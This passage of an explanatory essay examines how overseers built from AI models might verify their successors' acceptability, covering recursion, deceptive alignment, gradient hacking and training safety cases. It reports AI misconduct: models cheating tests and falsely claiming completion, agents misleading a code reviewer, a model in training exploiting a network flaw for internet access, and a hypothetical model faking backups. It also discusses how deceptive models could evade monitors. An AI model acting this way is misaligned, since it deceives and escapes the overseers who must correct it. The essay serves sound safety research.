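The conditions overlap even within the scheme. Suppose condition 1 holds for the overseer's own estimate of the total risk, before Adv has contributed anything. Then whenever the true risk is above ε, the estimate must be at least ε, because a lower one would violate condition 1. The description "an input on which M is unacceptable" is therefore already a witness in the weak sense that Hubinger needs, and Adv can give it without searching. If the scheme allows that description, conditions 2 and 3 follow from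 condition 1.

The converse also holds. If Adv finds a witness against every model whose risk is above ε, and the overseer waits for Adv's findings before estimating the risk, then the overseer will never mistakenly approve such a model, as condition 1 requires.

The company wants its overseer to reject every bad model and approve at least one good one, and conditions 1 and 4 are enough to express this. Conditions 2 and 3 describe how a real overseer might reject every bad model. An overseer that could read the total risk directly from a model's parameters would not need them. Any realistic overseer, however, would probably need someone to point it to the right place, and would therefore depend on both.

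The four conditions are not sufficient either, and the recursion problem is only one reason. A model that refuses every request meets condition 4 as worded, and such a model is easy to find and easy to show to be acceptable. In discussing the condition, Hubinger also asks that the model be competitive, meaning roughly that it performs about as well as models built without these safeguards. This makes the condition much harder to meet.

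Training on L_M could also fail to find a suitable model even if one exists. Christiano notes that adversarial training may converge slowly or not at all, although he thinks this is much less likely to be fatal than the failures an adversary misses.

The company also has to base its decision to release M on the total risk rather than the penalty. It should release M only if the overseer's estimate of the total risk is below ε. The penalty determines which risk training reduces next, but it can be low when the total risk is high, as it is for the model with 200 small failures.

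Finally, an acceptability guarantee is a *justified* claim, so condition 1 must be true and the company must have some reason to believe it. Comparing the overseer's estimates with the failures that actually occur would work if ε were one in ten. But if ε is one in a million, this check has the same limit as testing, because the company would need thousands of completed deployments to tell a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, and each would carry the risk being measured.

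## Keeping the overseer acceptable when it is built from the model it judges

The four conditions do not solve the recursion problem, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes as how to prevent Amp(M) from behaving unacceptably if M is behaving unacceptably. This problem affects every part of the scheme, because the adversary, the acceptability check and both probability estimates come from Amp(M), which relies on copies of M.

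To catch an unacceptable M, the copies must have enough information to expose its fault and must report it honestly. Suppose the server company's overseer asks twenty copies whether M would fake a backup in response to a forged order, and all twenty answer no. If M has an objective that a truthful answer would endanger, every copy shares that objective, so twenty denials provide little more evidence than one.

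Hubinger needs the guarantee to hold only for models that training could actually reach. It doesn't matter if Amp(M) would be useless against a thoroughly deceptive M, as long as training never produces one. The problem is then how to keep the judge trustworthy as training moves from one version of the model to the next.

### An argument by induction

Suppose that developers produce versions M_0, M_1, M_2 and so on, and that the overseer built from each version judges the next. An argument by induction would show that every version is acceptable, however long the series, from three premises:

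- The starting judge, Amp(M_0), is acceptable.
- Training under an acceptable judge produces an acceptable next model.
- Amplifying an acceptable model produces an acceptable judge.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine a similar chain in plans to automate safety research. Agent 0 provides the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. They use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

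If amplification begins with a model that answers at random, the starting judge is about as trustworthy as the person in it. Hubinger thinks people probably have to be part of Amp(M), at least at first, to make it more aligned and more capable than M. But the plans Bowkis and colleagues discuss start from agents that can already write code and run experiments, so developers need separate evidence that they can trust these agents. Recent models would not obviously meet the server company's standard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished 29% of the time. This need not be scheming as they define it, but it is the kind of false report the company forbids.

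The oversight problem is how to get from an acceptable judge to an acceptable next model, and the judge's acceptability alone does not guarantee this. Since honest mistakes count as acceptable, an acceptable judge may sincerely approve a dangerous model. For the induction to work, each version must be both acceptable and good enough at judging its successor. Bowkis and colleagues add a similar requirement in a footnote. If an agent will do the next round of safety research, its safety assessment must also estimate whether people can evaluate that research well enough to judge the generation after that agent.

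Bowkis and colleagues mainly argue that the chain can break without any sabotage. Researchers can't safely release an advanced model to see whether it does serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it shows. People often judge this badly. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, and some of the agents' mistakes will be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

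Studies that are each sound can still lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose five studies each find that a new model is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. Studies by copies of one agent are more likely to share assumptions than studies by different people, so a judge built from copies can easily be overconfident.

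The premise about amplification is also uncertain. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. This is only indirect evidence about Amp(M), because a team working towards a goal differs from a person asking copies for advice. But it shows that a group can behave worse than its members do alone. In the server company, one copy might find the largest files, another might write a script to delete them, and a third might run it, without any of them considering that the files are backups.

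Amplification also multiplies small risks. Suppose M gives an unacceptable answer once in a thousand calls, and the person consults a thousand copies to reach one verdict. If the answers are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is unacceptable. If the copies all answer the same question, a majority vote can discard the bad answer. But if they answer subquestions and each answer feeds into the next, one unacceptable answer can "infect" everything that depends on it, in the words of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Debates that break claims into smaller claims have the same weakness.

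### Letting an earlier version judge later ones

Hubinger proposes building the judge from an older version of M that developers already trust. M then only has to remain unable to deceive this older judge until the next inspection. Let r be the smallest number of training steps after which a new version could convince the old judge that it is acceptable when it is not. A version can become unacceptable in far fewer than r steps, as long as the old judge can still detect this.

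Suppose r is 8 and developers trust M_0. They can rely on Amp(M_0) to judge M_1 to M_7, but perhaps not M_8. After seven steps, they ask Amp(M_0) to look for the first version with a fault. There are eight possibilities, because the fault may have started in any of the seven versions or there may be no fault. A binary search halves the possibilities with each check, so it needs at most three checks.

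For example, suppose M starts faking backups at M_5. Amp(M_0) checks M_4 and finds nothing wrong, then finds the fault in M_6 and then in M_5. The developers retrain from M_4 in a way that prevents the fault. If M_4, M_6 and M_7 all pass, M_7 can become the trusted version, and Amp(M_7) can judge M_8 to M_14.

Binary search assumes that a fault persists once it appears. If only M_3 fakes backups, the search will check M_4, M_6 and M_7 and miss the fault. Missing it may be harmless if later training really removed it, but not if M_3 was already running the company's servers or wrote data that later versions learned from. Checking all seven versions would find the fault, but would take a little over twice as many checks.

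A wrong verdict is more serious. Suppose the fault starts at M_3, and Amp(M_0) detects it in M_6 and M_5 but misses it in M_4. The developers will then retrain from M_4, believing it to be sound, and the new versions will start with the fault.

It is also hard to know what r is. If developers wait too long, the old judge may give them a reassuring verdict, and they may never learn that they passed the limit. They would therefore want to inspect early enough to leave a buffer. Hubinger expects better oversight to make the recursion problem easier, because a judge that is harder to deceive lets developers wait longer between inspections.

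Christiano warned in 2018 that many rounds of finding faults and retraining to remove them might eliminate the faults that people can understand and leave the ones they cannot. He thought that developers who had any doubts about their methods and discovered a potentially catastrophic fault should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Learned overseers probably also have errors that a capable model could exploit, since, according to the FAR.AI essay, no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem is known to have withstood a well-resourced attack. The essay also argues that when M learns by imitating an amplified overseer, training does not reward it for exploiting the overseer's errors, and that a single final check is hard to exploit because M cannot learn to pass it by trial and error. Hubinger's scheme loses some of this protection, because it trains M to lower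 the overseer's estimate of risk, and M gets another attempt each time it is retrained after failing an inspection.

### Carrying trust forward by proof

In 2018, Christiano also described how to carry trust from one step of amplification to the next by verification, which means proving that no input can make a model violate a specification. Nobody knows how to write a specification of acceptable behaviour, so Christiano suggests using a trusted model of the overseer as the specification. If the overseer is an amplified version of a process, and developers have a trusted model of that process, they can amplify the model to get a trusted model of the overseer.

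This model may be too slow for everyday use, but developers need it only for verification. They can train a faster model, prove that it never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic, and amplify the faster model in the next step.

The first step still requires a trusted model. Christiano lists three options, all of which he considers plausible: restricting the model to a small range of questions, using a weaker model, or replacing the human with an explicit and simple core of reasoning. The first two should make a worst-case guarantee easier to obtain, and the third would avoid having to model a person.

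A valid proof holds for every input, so this method would lose no reliability at the steps it covers. Hubinger's old judge, by contrast, might miss something each time. But an error in the first trusted model would carry over into every later one, because each proof only shows that a model meets the standard passed down to it.

Verification may also take too many queries to be practical. A commenter on Christiano's post suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training does, especially in complex environments. Christiano replied that verification might add little to the total if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself is hard to learn. Acceptability is supposed to be easy to satisfy. Even so, he did not think any of his ways of obtaining a specification was satisfactory on its own.

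### How small losses add up

With r equal to 8, trust moves forward seven versions at a time, so it takes 50 hand-overs to get from M_0 to M_350. Suppose each hand-over has a 99% chance of producing an acceptable and competent judge, given that all the earlier ones did. The chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99^50, or about 61%. With a 99.9% chance at each hand-over, it is about 95%. To keep the total chance of failure below one in a million, the company would need the chance of failure at each hand-over to be below about one in 50 million.

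The later hand-overs may be safer than this if a single blind spot causes most failures, because a chain that has survived the early hand-overs probably doesn't have that blind spot. But if it does, consulting a second version of the model won't help much. Recovering from a failed hand-over is also difficult, because an unacceptable model may then be in charge of all the later checks. The company would need some other way to notice the failure, such as people who keep examining the evidence themselves.

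### How well weaker models oversee stronger ones

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that a chain of this kind succeeds. Up to 14 language models played four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. The paper rates each model's skill on each side using the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games for every one the opponent wins. It relates these ratings to the model's general Elo on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

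They then imagined a trusted overseer, a more capable target, and several steps between them. At each step, the current overseer has to win against a stronger model, which then becomes the next overseer. They multiplied the chances of success at each step and chose the number of steps that gave the best result. These are their estimates for a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
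| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognise a program that contains a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. None of the games comes close to the 99% in the example above. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models that Engels and colleagues used were only 274 points apart.

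Their formula shows when dividing a large gap into smaller ones helps. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side, and the target is 800 points ahead of the first overseer. The table gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds, calculated from the formula. The middle column is for a game that gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and the right-hand column is for a game that favours neither side.

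| Number of steps | Overseer has an advantage | Neither side has an advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier to win but increase the number of contests the overseer must win. When the overseer has the advantage, four steps are best. Without it, every extra step lowers the chance of success. So frequent inspections may not be enough for Hubinger's scheme. The judge also needs an advantage over a model of its own strength, such as the ability to examine how that model works. However, the formula may underestimate the chance of success with very small steps, because it treats each inspection as independent even if the model has barely changed.

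Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight game should favour the overseer from the start, and that general ability should improve oversight more than evasion. Debate met the second condition, because judges improved with general ability while debaters did not become noticeably better at misleading them. Wargames met it too, but its overseer had the lowest chance of success of the four games, so the condition is not enough by itself. In Backdoor Code, evaders gained more from general ability than overseers did. But stronger models gained mostly by writing more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

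Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they acknowledge that failures in a real chain may depend on one another. They also used prompts to make models deceptive, which is easier than producing deception through training but may be a poor guide to deception that arises that way. Winning at Mafia shows that an overseer can identify a deceiver, but the next step in the chain needs a trustworthy model, and the games don't show that oversight can produce one.

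### Models that train other models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes closer to the missing step. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it targeted ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

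In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and brought the checkpoint to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The score came from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model into simulated situations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

This shows that a model can help to align a stronger one, but the two models were very close in ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the 65% partly reflects selection of the solution that did best on that audit. The experiment did not test whether Sonnet 5 could recognise a fault that the stronger model was trying to hide.

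The main experiments had a better test of whether improvements would generalise, but the researcher was much stronger than the model it was correcting. The researchers were agents based on Opus 4.8, and they worked on small open models with about 30 minutes of training for each attempt. They tried to raise scores on several benchmarks at once without reducing general ability, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved performance on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Improvements from optimising only one benchmark did not generalise, so a successor that satisfies a narrow judge may not have improved more broadly.

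The agents' best methods also scored higher than ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers made proposals for. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents chose the best of roughly 150 attempts. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reports that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about research that nobody can score reliably, and neither result answers that concern. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

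Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules (some attempts fell into more than one group). None of these attempts became the reported method for any problem.

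The last group matters most for recursion because Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and reviewed their code, confirming the suspected cheating. The reviewer recognised some misconduct by copies of itself, which is encouraging. But the 2.4% includes only the cases it recognised, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. If a model shared a hidden objective with its reviewer, the same procedure might detect no cheating at all.

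### Overseers that are independent of the model

Developers could avoid the recursion problem by building the overseer without M. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) restrain an agent with a group of separate overseers that may be weaker than it. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and a safe default, such as doing nothing, is always available. The overseers score every action, and the system penalises those whose scores differ greatly from the default's. A caution setting determines how much weight this penalty has against the agent's own preferences.

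The system adjusts its caution according to whether each action turns out to be a violation. If the target is a violation rate of 5%, each violation raises the caution setting 19 times as much as a safe action lowers it, so the two balance when one action in twenty is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate will not exceed the target, even if someone chooses the situations to defeat the system. In a test on programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the experimenters had made adversarial, and the violation rate was close to the target.

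The proof requires a safe default, and someone has to notice each violation so that the system can become more cautious. It does not require the overseers to be as capable as the agent, or even to be right. A limit on the long-run rate of violations is useful for mistakes that the server company can detect and repair. It does not prevent the first deletion of the only copy of a database, and the system cannot respond to a faked backup that nobody discovers.

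## Keeping training away from models the overseer cannot judge

An overseer that would miss a faked backup may still be able to stop training from producing a model that fakes one. This is all that the approach in Hubinger's 2019 post needs, because the overseer only has to judge the models that training passes through. He worked out what this requires in a later account of *acceptability verification*, mostly written around 2020.

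The resulting guarantee is weaker than one that covers every possible model. Hubinger thinks an overseer would fail if it had to tell whether any model it might be given was deceptive. One critic thought this was probably false unless the model was much smarter than the overseer, because developers could train an overseer to become very good at detecting deception. But that training would require examples of deceptive models, and a model that hides its aims better than those examples might still escape detection. Hubinger would rather arrange training so that the overseer never has to judge such a model.

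### Checking a stricter condition

The account uses three statements about a model M, each of which is either true or false:

- S(M): M is not catastrophic, which means that it avoids whatever developers are most anxious to avoid, such as deception.
- A(M): M meets a condition that developers have chosen to check, called the acceptability predicate.
- O_A(M): the overseer believes that M meets this condition.

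A model can fail A and still avoid every act on the server company's list, so S is closer than A to acceptable behaviour in the earlier sense. S is deliberately weak and does not require M to be useful or to want what people want. Ordinary training has to provide those qualities. Hubinger also assumes nothing about how models that fail S respond to inspection or training, because they may be trying to defeat both.

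Hubinger's usual example of A is myopia. A model must care about what happens after training to have a reason to deceive its developers during it, and a myopic model cares only about its immediate task. Hubinger therefore expects a model to stop being myopic before it becomes deceptive. If the overseer notices the loss of myopia, developers can correct the model before it has any motive to deceive them.

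A check for deception comes later than a check for myopia, when the model may already be trying to defeat it. A model that passes may also become deceptive later. Myopia should rule out future deception too, as long as the model stays myopic.

### What the two basic conditions exclude

The *basic acceptability condition* is that every model that meets A is non-catastrophic, or A(M) → S(M). Whether this holds depends on what S means. Suppose the server model is myopic: it optimises only for its current request, and it earns a high mark for any report that looks complete. It may skip the backup and falsely report it as done. Myopia may exclude deception that serves a long-term aim, but the company would need a further condition to exclude lies that serve only the current request.

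Even for long-term deception, developers need an argument that covers every model that meets A, including models that develop unexpectedly. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* criticises a similar plan to shape a model's early objective, for instance by making it averse to risk, so that it never becomes deceptive. The plan blocks one way deception might develop. But nobody has established a formal connection between the objective developers train on and the objective a model acquires, so the plan does not guarantee that a model won't become deceptive.

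The *basic oversight condition* is that if a model is non-catastrophic and the overseer thinks it meets A, then it does meet A (S(M) ∧ O_A(M) → A(M)). This is weaker than the first of Hubinger's four conditions from 2019, which required a low estimate of risk to be right even for a dangerous model. The overseer may be completely wrong about catastrophic models, and it may reject models that meet A. It fails the condition only if it approves a non-catastrophic model that does not meet A, perhaps because it is checking something else, such as whether the model talks about the future.

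Three yes-or-no statements allow eight combinations. The two basic conditions exclude three of them, which leaves five kinds of model:

| Kind of model | Not catastrophic (S) | Meets the condition (A) | Overseer approves (O_A) | Zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Effective |
| Overseer-disallowed | Yes | Yes | No | Buffer |
| Acceptability-disallowed | Yes | No | No | Buffer |
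| Detectable catastrophic | No | No | No | Danger |
| Undetectable catastrophic | No | No | Yes | Danger |

The models in the buffer zone are harmless, but the overseer rejects them. Developers give up these models in return for an early warning.

### Why training should stay out of the danger zone

Three more conditions concern the path that training takes:

- *Safe initialisation*: training does not start in the danger zone.
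- *The buffer condition*: no single training step can take an effective model into the danger zone.
- *The oversight gradient condition*: in the buffer zone, every training step moves the model further from the danger zone.

If all five conditions hold, training never produces a catastrophic model. Safe initialisation means that the first model is either effective or in the buffer zone. If it is effective, the buffer condition prevents the next step from reaching the danger zone. If it is in the buffer zone, the oversight gradient condition does the same. Either way, the next model is effective or in the buffer zone, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

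The two basic conditions ensure that this argument covers every case. Without basic acceptability, a model that meets A and has the overseer's approval could already be catastrophic. Without basic oversight, a harmless model could fail A and still have the overseer's approval. Such a model would be neither effective nor in the buffer zone, so no condition would limit where the next step could take it.

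Most training uses a random sample of data at each step, so Hubinger concedes that "every step" is probably too strong and hopes for nearly every step. But small risks add up over training steps, as they do over hand-overs between judges. If each of a run's 100,000 steps has an independent one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule that applies to it, the chance that at least one does is about 10%.

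### How training could still reach it

In the most dangerous case, training turns an effective model directly into a catastrophic one that the overseer cannot detect. The overseer approves of the model throughout, so nobody gets a warning. This violates the buffer condition. It could happen because small changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can cause abrupt changes in behaviour. Suppose the server model reports honestly because it assigns a value of 0.501 to an honest report and 0.499 to a false one. A tiny update could give the false report the higher value and change every report the model writes.

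Hubinger acknowledges that the buffer condition could be very hard to meet if such jumps are common. He also notes some evidence that very large models need relatively few training steps, which would mean that each step changes the model more. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* adds that a fairly short piece of extra code could turn any model into a treacherous version of itself. Training may still have difficulty finding that code, but if it exists, developers could not assume that dangerous models are very different from safe ones.

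The buffer may also disappear as the model becomes more capable. A model that starts to deceive early in training will probably do it badly, and the overseer will notice. After several such cases, developers may conclude that deception always comes with warning signs, but a more competent model could hide its deception from the start.

It is also disputed whether there is any warning to detect. *Deep deceptiveness* considers a model that would in fact benefit from deceiving its developers. As the model gets better at exploiting useful facts of all kinds, its general skills will tend to combine in ways that exploit this fact too, even though none of them looks deceptive on its own. This is a strong objection if A is the absence of suspicious reasoning. It is weaker if A is myopia, which concerns what a model cares about rather than how it reasons, but an overseer may find myopia harder to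 check.

Experiments could provide some evidence. *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* argues that researchers should be able to demonstrate some precursors of deception, even if they cannot demonstrate deception itself before it becomes dangerous. They could then compare ways of building AI and choose one less likely to lead to deception. Such experiments could show that a precursor came before deception in the models studied, but a more capable model might pass through that stage too quickly for anyone to see it.

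On another path, the overseer catches the model deceiving, and the warning disappears after further training. The model may have learned to deceive better, because training adjusts it in whichever direction most improves the overseer's evaluation. To the developers, this looks the same as training having fixed the fault. A sufficiently advanced model might even influence its own training to become better at deceiving, which researchers call *gradient hacking*. Hubinger therefore includes detectable catastrophic models in the danger zone. He warns against relying on a system that corrects deception after it appears, even if the system works well at first.

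A model can also enter the buffer zone and keep going, which violates the oversight gradient condition. Training rewards the server model both for the quality of its work and for the probability the overseer assigns to it being myopic. If planning ahead improves the work, the two rewards push the model in opposite directions, and the stronger one determines how it changes. The overseer's estimate also has to vary between similar models. If it is close to zero for all of them, only the reward for good work affects training.

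Finally, training may start in the danger zone. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for a network with random weights. By one hypothesis, such a network already contains something like the finished network, and training brings it out. But to be deceptive, that hidden part would have to understand the training process, and Hubinger doubts that it would.

Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) is riskier because the model has already learned a lot. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to begin new training runs from the same base model. Restarting from the base model is safer than training the finished model to look honest, but safe initialisation still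 requires evidence about the base model.

### When the overseer's verdict becomes a target

By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable when people optimise for it. Training optimises a model for the overseer's verdict, which explains the earlier worry that training might teach the model to deceive. It also explains Hubinger's reply that, as long as the model is not yet deceptive, the only danger is overfitting.

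The five conditions support this reply because they prevent deceptive models from arising. However, overfitting can break one of them, basic oversight, by leading training to a harmless model that the overseer wrongly approves. The argument then no longer rules out a step into the danger zone.

This can happen even with an accurate overseer. Suppose that 1% of the models that training might produce are myopic, and the overseer approves all of these. The other 99% are harmless but not myopic, and the overseer wrongly approves 1% of them. Out of 10,000 models, it approves 100 that are myopic and 99 that are not. If training continues until it finds a model the overseer approves, the chance that this model fails A is about half.

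Developers usually detect overfitting with data kept out of training. They could do the same here by reserving some inspection methods for a final check. The check becomes less reliable each time developers retrain a model after it fails. The check is also less informative if the reserved methods have the same blind spots as those used in training.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Hubinger gives Rice's theorem as one reason not to check for deception directly. By this theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

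To see why, suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program will ever delete the backups. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P where it can do no harm and then deletes the backups. The new program deletes the backups exactly when P finishes, so the procedure could tell us whether P finishes. This is the halting problem, and mathematicians have proved that no procedure can solve it for all programs.

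Developers may still be able to prove that one particular program is safe, despite the theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply to a network that reads an input of limited length, performs a fixed number of calculations and stops, because a tester could in principle try every input. With 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, however, there are about 10^4,699 inputs, far too many to test in practice. The theorem is relevant to an agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes, because such an agent can behave like any program.

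The theorem also does not rule out an overseer that rejects every model it cannot verify. This overseer would never approve a dangerous model. It would reject some safe ones, but the basic oversight condition permits this.

If developers replace deception with myopia but define myopia by what a model does on every possible input, the theorem still applies, because myopia is then a property of behaviour. They avoid the theorem only if A concerns how the model works inside. Such a property is like whether a program contains a loop, which a programmer can see from the program's text. The stronger reasons for checking a precursor are that the model is not yet resisting inspection and that developers get an earlier warning.

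### The cost of a wide buffer

Developers could easily satisfy the five conditions by choosing an A that only a model that does nothing would meet, but that model would be useless. Hubinger therefore adds two conditions. The *performance competitiveness condition* is that the best effective model is not much worse than the best non-catastrophic model. He leaves catastrophic models out of the comparison because, if deceptive models are better at the work, developers have to accept worse performance or look for a different kind of model. The *training competitiveness condition* is that checking A does not make training much harder or slower.

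A wider buffer makes the buffer condition easier to meet but reduces performance competitiveness, because developers cannot use the models in the buffer zone even though they are all harmless. If the overseer inspects the model only every N steps, the buffer must be wide enough that training takes more than N steps to get from an effective model to the danger zone.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number describes how many days ahead the server model cares about. Deception becomes worthwhile at 30 days, when the next retraining is due, and one training step can add at most five days. If the overseer inspects every step, it can approve models that look up to 24 days ahead. If it inspects every fourth step, training could add 20 days between inspections, so the limit falls to nine days. The company can then no longer use a model that plans its storage two weeks ahead.

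More frequent inspection allows a narrower buffer but slows training. If training has to pause for an hour for each inspection, inspecting every step of a 100,000-step run would add more than 11 years. Inspecting every fourth step would still add nearly three. The company would need much faster inspections, or a model that changes much less at each step.

Making A very detailed has a different drawback. If A specifies exactly how the model must work, developers cannot train a model that is more competent than they know how to specify, and training such models is the main reason for using machine learning. Hubinger therefore looks for conditions that require as few and as simple facts about a model's internals as possible.

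### Safety cases for training runs

AI companies have started to demand evidence of safety during training, though not in the form of Hubinger's conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

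In August 2026, OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its models' behaviour and its own safeguards. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does. Smaller runs can reveal problems using less compute, but a larger run may produce kinds of model that none of the smaller ones produced.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, went further, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration, because the added complexity of each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

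Some of OpenAI's guidelines address the same problems as Hubinger's conditions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat to get a good score, which would help keep training moving in a safe direction. Automated graders should also not see a model's written reasoning. This addresses Goodhart's law, because training then cannot directly reward reasoning that merely looks innocent.

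OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. This is the closest the guidelines come to checking a precursor. Recognising a test is harmless in itself, but a model that behaves well only in tests has to be able to recognise them. Using this ability as A would probably mean giving up more capable models, because models are likely to get better at recognising tests as they become more capable.

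Under other guidelines, described in IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, any one of several senior managers can stop a run, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model's output, for example to create training data or grade other models. Otherwise, the misaligned model could influence later models even after the developers had discarded it.

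thezvi called the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted any attempt at misconduct to count as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. By Hubinger's standard, that would still be late, because a model that makes a strategic attempt is probably in the danger zone already.

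OpenAI also prepares for that possibility. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training. It therefore depends heavily on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Hubinger's conditions provide no protection once a model has become catastrophic, but isolation can limit what it does.

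Isolation can fail too. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes how a model in training used a network configuration flaw on 20 September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The system reduces the harm a model can do during training, but someone still has to recognise when to give the command. It also doesn't show that the finished model is safe to release.

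A later proposal would link such evidence to capability. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models, which OpenAI finds harder as capabilities grow. Stopping while monitoring still works would provide something like a buffer. But a model that is easy to monitor can still be dangerous, so this criterion does not meet the basic acceptability condition.

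The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Unless the other evaluations detect those gains, a model could become much more capable without reaching the threshold that would trigger a check.

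## When the overseer's probability of failure can be trusted

Developers who release a model based on an overseer's estimate rely on the first of Hubinger's four conditions, which is that if the risk of unacceptable behaviour in deployment is below ε according to P_M, the true risk is also below ε. This requires the overseer to have the right concept of unacceptable behaviour and to judge correctly how often it will occur.

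### Estimating the right thing

Hubinger assumes that the line between acceptable and unacceptable acts is clear enough for developers to train a model to recognise it. Suppose the server company's overseer counts a report as honest if every sentence in it is true. M writes "the backup job ran at 2 a.m." about a job that ran and failed. The overseer may predict the frequency of literal lies perfectly, but its estimate will leave out misleading reports like this one. More data won't help, because the overseer will misclassify the new cases in the same way.

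Researchers who estimate risks usually have to replace the behaviour they care about with something a program can check. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. An estimate could predict GPT-4's answers exactly and still be wrong about how often the code has bugs. Jones and colleagues mostly forecast the probability of one particular harmful answer or keyword. Calculating this takes little computation, but a model can convey the same information in other words.

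### Calibration and accuracy

Even with the right concept, an overseer can be very good at catching unacceptable models and still give untrustworthy estimates. Suppose developers produce 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are unacceptable, meaning that their risk is above ε. The overseer clears 2 of these 100 and 45 of the 900 acceptable ones. It has caught 98% of the unacceptable models, but 2 of the 47 models it cleared (4.3%) are unacceptable.

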